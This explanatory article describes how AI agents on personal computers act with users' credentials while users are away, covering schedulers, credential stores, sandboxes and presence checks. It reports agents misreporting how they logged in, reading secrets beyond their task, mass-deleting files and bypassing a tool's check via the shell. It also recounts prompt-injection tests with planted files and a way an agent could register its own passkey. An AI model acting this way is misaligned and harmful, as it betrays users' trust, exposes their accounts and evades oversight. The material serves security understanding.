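# AI agents that run on a person's own computer and act with their credentials while they are away

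## How an agent on a personal computer works while its user is away

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Some agents run on a person's own computer under that person's login, with access to their files and signed-in accounts, and can work for hours while the person is away. Such an agent may edit documents, submit code, answer email or book a restaurant table, and the services it uses usually record each action as the account holder's own.

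Programmers had these tools first, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A wider public met them through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and people message it through WhatsApp or Telegram as they would a human contact (Sims, *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*). In late January 2026 it collected 100,000 stars, a rough gauge of interest, within a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the programming education site freeCodeCamp. Much of the attention came from one developer's story of having the agent handle car dealers' emails over several days and get $4,200 off the price. Installing it took some skill until version 2.0 came out at the end of August with a simpler set-up, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier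 setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). In September, large companies released agents for the general public. Meta launched Muse, whose downloads an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News described as skyrocketing, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents it calls dots. Both Muse and dots run mainly on the companies' computers, not the user's.

### The loop

The agent runs in a loop, which freeCodeCamp outlines in a few lines of pseudocode. The program sends the model all the text gathered so far, including the user's instruction and the results of earlier steps. If the model returns plain text, the program delivers it as a reply and stops. Otherwise, the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

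The program that executes the model's requests is called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word for the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. Without a harness, the model can only produce text. The agent can change files or send data over the network only when the harness executes a request, and the harness can refuse the request or ask the user to approve it first.

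In this invented example, Maya is a programmer whose team keeps its code in Git, a system that stores each change as a "commit" with an author's name. Programmers "push" their commits to a shared copy on a server. A few days ago, Maya told the agent on her laptop to fix any test that fails overnight and to let the team know. At 02:00, while she sleeps, the harness starts a run. The model requests the test suite, and the output shows one failure. It requests the source file, then an edit to that file, then the tests again, which now pass. It then commits the fix, pushes it under Maya's account and messages a colleague that the fix is done.

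Up to the second run of the tests, this example is nearly the same as Anthropic's illustration of what Claude might do when told to fix failing tests. Maya supplied one sentence. The agent chose the file, made the edit, and wrote the commit and the message by working in a loop, where each step depended on the result of the one before. Anthropic describes runs that chain dozens of such actions.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed early instructions. This is a bigger problem when the user is away, because nobody is there to repeat a lost instruction. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

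### Local, offline, and whose account it is

A "local" agent's harness runs on the user's computer, but its model usually runs elsewhere. TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw as a lightweight layer that leaves the heavy computation to cloud services, which is why it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer costing about $80. Some users choose to run a small model on their own machine. With Anthropic's Remote Control, a user can steer a session on their computer from elsewhere. The files and tools stay on that computer and commands run there, but the model can work on a file only if the harness sends it the contents. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* states that all traffic travels through Anthropic's servers, so the document's statement that "nothing moves to the cloud" can mislead.

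"Offline" describes the user. The computer normally needs a network connection, and a Remote Control session shuts down if it cannot reach the network for more than about ten minutes. An unattended run is work done while the user is not watching and cannot be expected to answer. The distinction is not sharp, since Claude can send a notification to the user's phone when it needs a decision, and a user who answers is attending for that moment.

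When the push from Maya's laptop reaches the server, the server makes two checks. Authentication establishes which account the request belongs to, using a credential, which is anything the service accepts as proof of an account, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in browser session. Authorization then determines whether that account may change the shared code. Maya's account passes both checks at 02:00, just as it would at noon. Because the agent used a credential already available on the laptop, neither check shows whether a person or a model wrote the request. Anthropic says Claude Code can do anything its user can do from the command line.

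The harness has its own permission settings, which apply on the laptop before any request leaves it. The push ordinarily includes no information about these settings, so the server would have received the same request whether Maya had set her agent to seek approval for every command or for none.

### What starts a run

The simplest way to start an agent is on a schedule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's desktop app checks the schedule every minute while it is open and starts a new session when a local task is due. Each task starts after a fixed delay of a few minutes, which spreads the load on Anthropic's servers. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, the app skips that run. A keep-awake setting prevents the computer from sleeping when idle, but closing the lid still puts it to sleep. When the computer wakes, the app checks whether each task missed any runs in the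 past seven days. If so, it starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and discards the rest, so a daily task that missed six days runs once.

A task set for 9am may run at 11pm if the computer slept all day. Anthropic suggests writing a limit into the instruction, for example that after 5pm the agent should skip the code review and only post a summary of what was missed. The scheduler does not enforce this limit, so it works only if the model follows it.

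Catch-up runs also mean that a task scheduled for when the user is away may start after they return. If Maya had closed her laptop at midnight, her 02:00 task would have started when she opened it at breakfast, when she might have been partway through changing the same files. By default, a local task works on the folder as it is, including unfinished changes, but the user can give each run a separate copy. The app shows a notification when a catch-up run starts. If a run triggers a permission prompt, it stalls until someone answers, which gives users a reason to save approvals in advance.

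OpenAI's Codex depends on the machine in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a task tied to a project requires the app to be running and the project to be on the disk. One example there, close to Maya's case, is a daily task in which the agent looks up the user's name in Git's settings, lists the commits made under that name, finds a bug that those commits introduced, and fixes it.

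OpenClaw's Gateway is a background program that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. Schedules run inside the Gateway, not the model, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. For most of the day, then, an "always-on" agent is an ordinary scheduler waiting for the next due time, and no model is running. OpenClaw also handles late jobs differently from Claude. When the Gateway starts up and finds overdue agent jobs, it reschedules them instead of running them at once.

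OpenClaw's best-known timer was the "heartbeat". According to its documentation in the spring of 2026, OpenClaw woke the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login) and told it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discarded so that the user saw nothing. OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how an upgrade turns old heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, which the user can edit, switch off or delete. A new set-up creates one such job, named Proactive check. It runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies another interval, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the owner by direct message.

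As before the change, OpenClaw skips the check if the checklist exists but is explicitly empty, and runs it if there is no checklist. With no checklist, according to the spring documentation, the model decided what to do. A user who leaves the default job on and never writes a checklist therefore hasn't chosen what the agent does or when it does it.

An event or an incoming message can also start a run. Anthropic's version, still a research preview, is called channels. Anthropic describes a channel as a plug-in that passes messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage, or alerts from other software, into a session already open on the user's machine. For example, when a team's automatic testing service reports a failure, the alert can arrive in a session where the agent already has the relevant files open. Events arrive only while the session is open, so constant coverage requires leaving one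 running in the background. Each approved plug-in keeps a list of permitted senders and silently drops messages from everyone else. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists other triggers, including new mail in a Gmail inbox, watchers for a chosen condition, and webhooks, which are requests that one program sends another when something happens. With any of these triggers, someone other than the user may determine when the agent runs and, often, part of the text the model reads.

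The last way to start the agent is to send it a task from a phone. Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* describes two features that use the person's own computer. With Dispatch, the user messages a task to the desktop app, which carries it out. With Remote Control, the user steers a session already running on the computer from the phone. In both cases the user has just decided that the task should be done now, and Dispatch can notify the phone when a coding session needs approval. The user is therefore much more closely involved than with a timer set last week, though still away from the computer. The computer has to be on with the software running, but nobody needs to be in front of it, and a computer can be awake while locked.

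In OpenClaw's early months, TechRadar reports, shops across Asia sold out of the Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that draws three to five watts when idle. The agent's need for a computer that stays awake helps explain the demand. Some owners bought a computer for the agent and seldom use it themselves. Sims recommends a dedicated device for security as well, since it keeps the agent off the machine that holds the user's main accounts.

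### Scripts and cloud agents

Unattended jobs are much older than language models. Years ago, Maya could have written a script to run the tests at 02:00 and email her the result, and it too would have used her account. OpenClaw's scheduler accepts plain commands and scripts as well as agent jobs. Its default time limits are five minutes for a script, ten minutes for a command and sixty minutes for a separate agent run.

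A script and an agent differ in when their steps are decided. A script's author writes the steps beforehand, so a competent reader can work out from the text which commands it may issue. A script can still fail, sometimes badly, on input its author never imagined, but even then it runs only commands that a person wrote. Maya's instruction to her agent contains no commands. The model composes them at run time, after receiving the test output, so the same instruction can lead to different edits on different nights. Maya could have read the script before going to bed, but not the agent's steps, which did not exist yet.

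Cloud agents also choose their steps at run time, but their harness runs on a company's machines. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports the launch of OpenAI's dots, which each have their own cloud computer and so keep working when the user's laptop is off. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and when it has no assigned task it does research through read-only connections, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Anthropic sells both arrangements and lets the user choose a local task for work that needs the files and tools on the machine, or a cloud task for work that has to run whatever state the machine is in. A dot starts with access to the services its user has connected to it, while an agent in Maya's terminal starts with access to whatever her login on that laptop already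 reaches, unless she or the harness narrows it.

A cloud agent such as a dot can also help with tasks on the user's own computer if the user allows it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without being given access. Meta's spokesman replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and that a user must turn on both a Mac security setting and a connector in Muse. Aten maintains that he did neither. On 2 October Apple announced, without naming any company, that it would add new controls to the Mac's operating system because of agents' growing access to mail, messages and browsing history, according to Boston 25 News.

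## How the agent comes to hold the user's authority

When Maya starts the harness, her laptop's operating system runs it under her account, and every program the harness starts, including Git, inherits that account. Operating systems decide most access by account. When a program tries to open a file, the system compares the program's account with the file's permissions, so the agent can usually read any file that Maya can. This is why the agent can push her code without anyone giving it the key.

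Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for power that a program has only because of the account it runs under, not because someone granted it for the task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. A skill on the user's machine inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it, without anyone authorizing its use of each credential. The alternative is to give a program access only to what its task requires, such as a single open file, but command-line programs seldom work this way.

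The authority isn't divided up inside the agent either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that every component of an agent such as OpenClaw, from the part that assembles the model's input to the part that checks permissions, runs with the privileges of the user who launched it. A fault in any of them can therefore expose everything the user can access. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, checked coding agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing, mostly protections. Ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, is a metaphor here, because the agent has the user's powers, not those of the operating system's core. Li, Huang and colleagues object that the agent has no less privileged level for untrusted material, so a command the model wrote after reading a stranger's web page runs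 with the same rights as one that Maya requested.

### What the account reaches

Many credentials are stored in plain files. Programmers normally keep their SSH keys, which prove an account to a remote server, in a hidden folder in the home directory. Passwords for cloud services are often in files with names such as .env or .aws/credentials, or in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Agents also store secrets of their own. In February, OpenClaw kept login tokens and keys in unencrypted files, according to the analysis of its code in *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026). OpenClaw's documentation in the spring gave the location of the file that holds a linked WhatsApp account's credentials. On macOS, Windows and Linux, file permissions can keep other users out of all these files, but they don't protect one program's files from another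 program when both run as Maya.

A passphrase protects an SSH key less once the key has been unlocked. To spare the user from retyping the passphrase, a background program called ssh-agent, which has nothing to do with AI, keeps the unlocked key in memory. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual, the program performs operations that need the private key and returns the results, but never sends out the key itself. However, any program running as the same user can request these operations, and Arch Linux's version of the *ssh-agent* manual warns that ssh-agent's connection point "is easily abused" in this way.

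Programmers who connect to a code server through a web address use a token, which Git can fetch from a helper program. Git's manual lists one helper that keeps tokens on disk indefinitely, which it discourages, and others that use the operating system's protected store, such as the keychain on a Mac. By default, Git reuses a token saved for one project for every other project on the same server.

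The protected stores differ in whether they distinguish one program from another. According to Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024), the Mac's keychain ties data to an app's identity. The standard Windows method protects secrets from other users of the computer, but not from a malicious program running as the logged-in user. Google therefore added a service to Chrome on Windows that runs with system privileges and checks which app is requesting decryption. On Linux, Chrome relies on the desktop environment's wallet. text/plain's *Local Data Encryption in Chromium* (2020) described the key to the browser's data as accessible to some or all of the user's programs on all three systems, and Google's later service changed that only for Windows.

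Browsers store logged-in sessions in cookies, small files that websites use to recognize a user. According to Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. Their remedy ties the session to a private key in the computer's security hardware, so a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere. Google turned this on by default for business users of Chrome on Windows in May (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). It does not protect against an agent that operates Maya's own browser, because that browser runs on the computer that holds the key and can prove it.

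macOS gives the most protection to messaging apps and personal documents. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that an app needs the user's consent before it opens files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop or iCloud Drive, or controls other apps. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) adds contacts, calendars, photos and the data of other third-party apps, which would include a chat program's stored messages. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) says the rules also apply to command-line tools, and that giving an app Full Disk Access is usually the simplest fix for access problems. macOS generally attributes a command-line tool's request to the app that launched it, so if Maya once gave her terminal Full Disk Access, an agent running in the terminal has it too. These protections don't cover her hidden folder of SSH keys, and Windows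 and Linux usually have no comparable check when an ordinary desktop program opens the user's own files.

Per-app guards check which program is requesting a secret, so an agent can also get around them by using a program that already has permission. The Mac's keychain may withhold Maya's token from an unfamiliar program but still release it to Git's own helper, which runs when the agent does an ordinary push.

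### Maya's push, step by step

At 02:00 the model returns a tool call containing the command "git push". From there the sequence is the one that would follow if Maya had typed it:

1. The harness starts a command-line shell, which starts Git. Both run under Maya's account and receive her environment variables.
2. Git finds the server's address in the project's settings. The form of the address determines whether it needs a token or an SSH key.
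3. For a web address, Git runs the credential helper with the instruction "get" and the name of the server, and the helper returns a username and token if it has a match. For an SSH address, Git starts the SSH program, which has ssh-agent sign data for this connection with Maya's private key.
4. The server verifies the token or signature and finds the account it belongs to. With SSH, the key alone settles this, because everyone connects to GitHub under the same login name, "git". GitHub's *Testing your SSH connection* shows the reply to a successful test, a greeting that contains the account's username.
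5. The server checks whether that account may write to the project. If it may not, the push fails, and GitHub's remedy is for the project's owner to give the account access.
6. The server adds the commits to the shared copy. The author's name inside each commit comes from Git's settings and plays no part in these checks.

On the laptop, the operating system compared accounts and the helper matched a server's name. Neither these checks nor the server's tested who or what had written the command.

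If Git finds no saved credential, it prompts for one in the terminal, where an unattended run would stall. Git's manual describes credential helpers as a way to avoid entering the same credentials repeatedly. Some helpers open a browser window for the first login and then work in the background. Because Maya doesn't have to enter her credentials each time, the agent can push while she sleeps.

### A default without prompts

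A harness can hold a command until the user approves it, but OpenClaw doesn't do this by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent runs commands on the host computer without approval prompts, and the document calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself." The document assumes a single trusted operator and treats approval prompts as guardrails for that person's intentions, not as a barrier against an attacker. It also states that, as a result, the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, and message anyone through the channels it has.

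The default suits unattended work, which would stall at an approval prompt, but it leaves the model's own choice as the last check before a command runs. OpenClaw's spring documentation offered a hardened configuration that blocks commands and file tools altogether. With those settings, the agent could still message Maya's colleague but couldn't fix the test.

OpenAI chose a more cautious default for Codex's control of desktop apps on Mac. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex needs macOS's permission to view the screen and control apps, and then asks the user to approve each app, although the user can select "Always allow". OpenAI warns that when Codex uses a browser where the user is signed in, websites may treat its approved clicks and form submissions "as coming from your account". It advises users to review those actions as if they were taking them themselves, and to stay present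 for payments and account settings.

Token, a security company, built an agent called Rehearsal that operates the company's own web platform inside the user's browser. According to Playtech.ro's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, the session cookie identified the signed-in person but not who was controlling the browser, so a click by the agent could look exactly like a click by the user.

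### Ways to narrow the reach

A sandbox limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. Maya could confine the agent to the project folder and cut off the network. The agent could then fix the test, but she would have to push the fix and tell her colleague herself in the morning. Each exception she makes so the agent can do those tasks also gives back some of the access the sandbox removed.

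The barrier has to surround the whole process. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an agent's file tool refused a write, but the same write went through the shell because the check was part of the file tool. The agent's settings also have to be outside the barrier, where the agent can't change them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that policy files don't constrain an agent that can rewrite them.

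When an agent has a separate operating-system account, ordinary file permissions help protect the user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes test releases of Windows that give each agent its own account and desktop session, with only limited access to the user's profile. With the user's consent, the agent can read and change files in six folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. Those folders hold a lot of personal material, but they don't include the hidden folders where keys are usually stored. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's because the agent's programs run under its own account.

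Testers found that Windows wouldn't sleep while the agent had an active conversation, and that at shutdown it could warn that someone else was still using the PC. The bigger drawback is that a new account starts with none of Maya's logins, so she has to set up each tool again. If she copies in her own GitHub token to save time, GitHub will still attribute the agent's pushes to her.

On a separate machine, the agent also no longer shares a disk with the user. In the spring, OpenClaw recommended a dedicated machine or container for an agent shared by a company's staff, with its own user, browser profile and accounts, and no login to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. Maya would have to buy and maintain the machine, and the agent would be less useful because she would have to send it anything it needed from her own files or mail. The agent's accounts matter more than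 the machine it runs on, because a new Mac Mini logged in to her email keeps the agent away from her files but still gives it her whole mailbox.

Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the credential instead of the computer. GitHub, for example, lets a programmer attach a "deploy key" to one repository, as it calls a project's store of code, and GitHub rejects an attempt to push to a different repository with it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey more elaborate designs. In some, software selects a token's scope by matching it to the task. Others use cryptography to ensure that an agent which passes its authority to a second agent can reduce that authority but never extend it. (Some tokens also name the agent, which changes what the service can record.)

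A person or program has to choose the token's scope before the agent has chosen its steps. A token that covers too little, or expires at 01:00, stops Maya's run. People also tire of approval requests and tend to grant too much, a difficulty that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) raises for any practical permission system. A narrow token provides little protection if the old, broad one is still readable on the same disk.

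The agent sends its request to an intermediary, a separate program that adds the credential and carries out the request without revealing the secret to the agent. ssh-agent already works roughly like this, but it signs for any program under Maya's account, so programs that can't steal her key can still use it. Newer designs also restrict how credentials are used. In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials executes only the operation that matches it. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service. Maya would also have to approve the operation before she went to bed, when the agent hadn't yet decided what to push.

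A service can also limit an agent's rights, if the service's owner cooperates. Token gave its agent, Rehearsal, fewer rights than the user has. Rehearsal can view dashboards but not change them, can't save anything without the user's approval, and leaves fields for secrets blank. Playtech.ro notes that this was possible because Token controlled both the agent and the platform. The same limits would not automatically apply to an outside agent in the same browser.

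The table compares four arrangements that Maya could choose for her overnight task.

| Setup | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own account, no prompts | Her files, saved tokens and signed-in websites, except what the operating system guards per app | Any file she can change, and any project or online account her logins reach | Pushes, email and chat messages in her name, and data to any address |
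| Strict sandbox: project folder only, no network | The project, and the system files needed to run the tests | The project folder | Nothing, except the text that the harness passes to the model |
| Separate account on her laptop, with the project folder shared and a key for one repository | The project, and files open to every user of the laptop | The project folder and that repository | Pushes to that repository, and data to any address |
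| Separate machine with its own accounts | Whatever she copies or forwards to it, or shares with its accounts | Its own files, and anything its accounts may edit | Pushes and messages from its own accounts, and data to any address |

The one-repository key stops the agent from pushing to Maya's other projects, but not from uploading the project's code to a stranger's website. Of the measures in the table, only the sandbox prevents the upload, and it also prevents the push.

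### "It can only do what I can do"

The agent's access rights don't exceed the user's, and a user might accept the first row of the table for that reason. If Maya can't write to a project, GitHub rejects her agent's push too. The agent may even be able to do less than she can. According to OpenAI, Codex's computer-use feature can't log in as an administrator or approve macOS's security prompts. OpenClaw applies similar reasoning to bug reports. It normally closes a report if hostile text only led the agent to misuse powers it already had, because no access barrier failed.

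Maya's access rights had always limited what happened under her account, and so had her own pace. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at that rate, about 466 files a second. The developer presumably had the right to delete all those files, but a person doing it by hand would have had time to notice the mistake and stop.

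A user's judgment also limits what they do with their access. Maya is allowed to read every secret on her laptop, but on a normal day she has no reason to open more than one. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead, and exposed live passwords. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. From the account, the assistant could have done all this without exceeding the user's rights. The findings come from a security vendor, which has an interest in alarming cases.

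The agent can also be manipulated by text that would not affect Maya. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports on tests in which Forever Security researchers started coding agents in that folder. Codex followed a planted file's instructions to install malware in more than 90 percent of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but about half the time it followed a different file and changed a setting, which sent the user's login token to the researchers' server. Maya would have seen only a page of dull engineering guidelines from an unknown source in either file, and could have closed it.

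Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* quotes Norm Hardy's 1988 description of a program that "serves two masters" and can't keep their authority separate. For a local agent, one master is the user and the other is whoever wrote the text it read last. In chat, this means that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, according to OpenClaw's documentation. In the first row of the table, that authority is everything Maya's account can reach.

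## What counts as the user being present

Presence means that a human is at the device when an action happens. A service across a network can't observe this, so it relies on evidence, and people often call that evidence "presence" too. For example, Maya's push at 02:00 reaches the server with a valid credential but no evidence that she is awake.

People tend to use "present" to cover four separate facts: the request carries a valid credential, the session is unlocked, a human is at the device, and that human understands and wants this particular act. Each can be true without the next. If Maya leaves her laptop open in a café and goes to the counter, the session is unlocked, but nobody, or the wrong person, is at the device. If she dismisses a prompt while reading something else, she is at the device but hasn't decided anything. A user can also want an act without being at the device. In one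 example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user might approve from a bus, with nobody at the computer that sends the request.

### Passwords and lock screens

A password used to be fair evidence that a person was present, because someone had to type it. Browsers that fill in saved passwords weakened that evidence long before agents did. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's own password manager or with 1Password. With either one, the website receives the correct password without anyone typing it.

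Locking a Mac or a Windows PC blocks the display, keyboard and mouse until someone unlocks it with a password, fingerprint or face scan, but it doesn't log the user out. Running programs continue under the user's account, with the same files and network connections, and a scheduler can start new ones. Maya's agent can therefore fix the test and push from a locked laptop, as long as the laptop stays awake.

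Agents that click through desktop apps are an exception because they need an unlocked desktop. Until May, users who wanted Codex to do this remotely had to leave their Mac unlocked, which heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* calls insecure.

### One-time codes

An authenticator app and a website share a secret. Each computes a short code from the secret and the current time, usually a new one every 30 seconds, and the website checks that the two codes match, which proves access to the secret. To send a code by text or email, the website picks one at random, sends it to the phone number or email address on file, and waits for someone to enter it. Entering an emailed code proves access to the mailbox.

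The US standards agency NIST ruled out emailed login codes in its 2017 digital identity guidelines because receiving an email doesn't prove possession of a particular device. Many websites email codes anyway. The same guidelines treated typing in a code from a separate device as a sign of intent, meaning that the user had responded to that login attempt. This was reasonable when the code was on a phone and only a person could copy it to the computer. But some password managers now store authenticator secrets next to the passwords, and a Mac can receive its owner's iPhone texts. An agent with access to either may be able to complete the login while the user is away.

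Instinct, an assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, runs on a cloud computer, but it holds its user's credentials much as a local agent does. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* describes its usual login process. Instinct enters the user's login details and, if the website requires a code, texts the user and types in the reply. Business Insider reported a case in which Instinct instead took the code from its user's mailbox, then gave an incorrect account of how it had logged in.

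The two logins would look alike to the website, since each ends with the right code. In the usual login, though, the user learns that a login is under way and can stop it by not answering. When the agent collects the code itself, no human has to do anything, and the user has to rely on the agent's account of the login, which in this case was wrong. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that an agent able to fetch a code from Gmail can also read everything else in the inbox. Inboxes often contain password-reset links, so access to one can open many other accounts.

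Some services look for signs in an account's behavior that the user is absent. Fingerprint recounts a CNN report about an investor who asked the AI assistant Instinct for a restaurant table and later found that the booking app Resy had deactivated his account. Instinct had been contacting Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day." No person contacts a booking app that often, but an agent that tried twice a day would not show this sign of absence. Fingerprint sells software that identifies Instinct's visits, and in the sample result it publishes, the identification has "medium" confidence.

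### The two flags in a passkey login

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with an authenticator, such as a phone, a laptop's security chip, a USB security key or a password manager. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* standard (WebAuthn), the website sends a fresh random value, called a challenge, and the authenticator returns a reply signed with the private key.

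The authenticator's reply includes two yes-or-no flags. "User present" means that the authenticator ran a presence test, typically by waiting for a touch. "User verified" means that it also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. This check happens on the user's side, so the website never receives the fingerprint. The authenticator signs the flags, so a program between it and the website can't change them without invalidating the signature.

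If a website sets user verification to "required", the login fails unless the reply has the "user verified" flag, according to Corbado's *WebAuthn user verification and user presence*. Under the default setting, "preferred", the website requests verification but accepts a reply without it.

W3C (2025) describes the signed reply as proving the "presence and consent" of the user who registered the passkey. The consent covers only the login. The signed data identifies the website and the login attempt, but normally doesn't describe what the user means to do next. Once the login succeeds, the website gives the browser a session cookie, and later requests carry the cookie without any flags. If Maya logs in with her fingerprint at 17:00, an agent using her browser at 02:00 can continue the same session. A bank can reduce this risk by asking for a fresh passkey reply before each payment. With Secure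 Payment Confirmation, a related W3C standard, the browser also displays the payee and the amount, and the authenticator's signature covers both. Of the checks in common use on the web, this comes closest to recording that a person wanted a particular act, although she may not have read the screen.

The flags are also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. For automated testing, WebAuthn defines virtual authenticators, software that a tester can set to report every time that the user is present and consents. An agent couldn't use one to sign in with Maya's existing passkey, because it wouldn't have the private key. But if it were already logged in as Maya on a website that lets users add passkeys without further checks, it could register a new passkey with a virtual authenticator and set the flags itself from then on.

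### Keys that need a touch

The ssh-agent program signs for any software running under Maya's account. Since 2020, OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported keys that depend on a USB security key. The key file on Maya's disk is useless without the hardware, which by default requires a touch before each signature. The signature includes a "user present" flag like the one in WebAuthn, and an OpenSSH server rejects signatures without the flag unless the account's settings on the server allow them. A stricter option also requires a PIN.

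If the SSH login requires a touch on a security key, Maya's agent can't complete it at 02:00 because she isn't there to touch the key. The key blinks until the attempt fails. Malware that had copied every file on the laptop couldn't log in without that touch either.

A touch shows that someone was at the security key during this login, but the key's blinking light doesn't show which program made the request. If Maya starts a push just as the agent starts one, she may approve the agent's by mistake. SSH can also keep a connection open and run later commands through it, so one touch in the evening may cover several pushes. Git can use the same kind of key to sign commits, and each touch then applies to the exact contents of one commit. The light doesn't show Maya those contents, so she has to look at the commit separately to know what she is signing.

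### Access that expects the user to be away

OAuth is a protocol that lets one application use an account at another service without learning the password. The user logs in to the service, reads a screen listing the access the application is requesting, and agrees. The application then receives an access token, which often lasts about an hour. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens after the first one expires.

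OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth, has a permission called "offline_access". The standard defines it as a request for a refresh token that works even when the user is not present, and normally requires the service to ask for the user's consent first. Google's version is the setting "access_type=offline". In both, "offline" describes the user, as it does for unattended runs.

Under this arrangement, the application's later requests don't count as evidence that the user is there. The service records when the user agreed, which application they authorized and what access they allowed, and the user can withdraw the agreement. When Maya's agent uses her browser cookie, the service has no such record and logs an ordinary visit. For applications that need the user to be present, OpenID Connect also lets them specify how recently the user must have logged in, and the login service asks for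 a new login if the last one is too old.

The table applies these checks to Maya's laptop during her overnight run.

| Check | What passing it proves | Could the agent pass at 02:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved password, token or cookie | The request can use the account | Yes |
| Code sent by email | Access to the mailbox | Yes, if it can read her mail |
| Code from an authenticator app | Access to the shared secret | Only if the secret is within its reach, for example in an open password manager |
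| Passkey on a USB security key | Someone touched the key during this login, and passed a PIN or fingerprint check if the website required one | No, but it could use a session she opened earlier |
| SSH key that needs a touch | Someone touched the key during this login | No, unless a connection is still open |
| Offline-access token | The user agreed at some earlier date | Yes, within the range she agreed to |

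### How Codex uses a locked Mac

On 21 May OpenAI announced that Codex could operate a Mac's apps "even when the screen is off and locked", on instructions from the user's phone, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* reported. OpenAI calls the feature locked use. According to its documentation from that month, it works like this:

1. The user turns on locked use in Codex's settings, having already given Codex permission to record the screen and control apps. Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple allows to take part in the Mac's unlocking procedure.
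2. After the Mac has locked, the user starts a task from a connected device, such as a phone.
3. When the task needs a desktop app, Codex checks whether the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted task. If it doesn't, Codex refuses, and the user has to unlock the Mac by hand.
4. The Mac unlocks for a short time, and Codex covers every display. MacRumors describes OpenAI's picture of the cover, which has the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock.
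5. Behind the cover, Codex clicks and types in the apps that the user has approved.
6. If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it automatically until someone unlocks it by hand.

Codex thus stops when it detects someone at the device. It can't tell whether that person is the owner, so it locks the screen and relies on the Mac's own password or fingerprint check. While Codex is working, the apps behind the cover run in an ordinary unlocked session, so an app that takes an unlocked desktop as a sign that the owner is there would be mistaken.

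In this sequence, the message from the phone is the evidence of the user's involvement. It suggests that the user wanted the task, but not that they wanted each click. The check in step 3 covers the unlock attempt, not what Codex does afterwards. If a web page manipulated Codex halfway through a legitimate task, the task would still be active. OpenAI says that other programs can't use the plug-in to unlock the computer. It also advises users to avoid tasks that involve secrets unless they are present and can approve each step. That advice is hard to reconcile with a feature designed for people who are away, and following it is largely left to the user.

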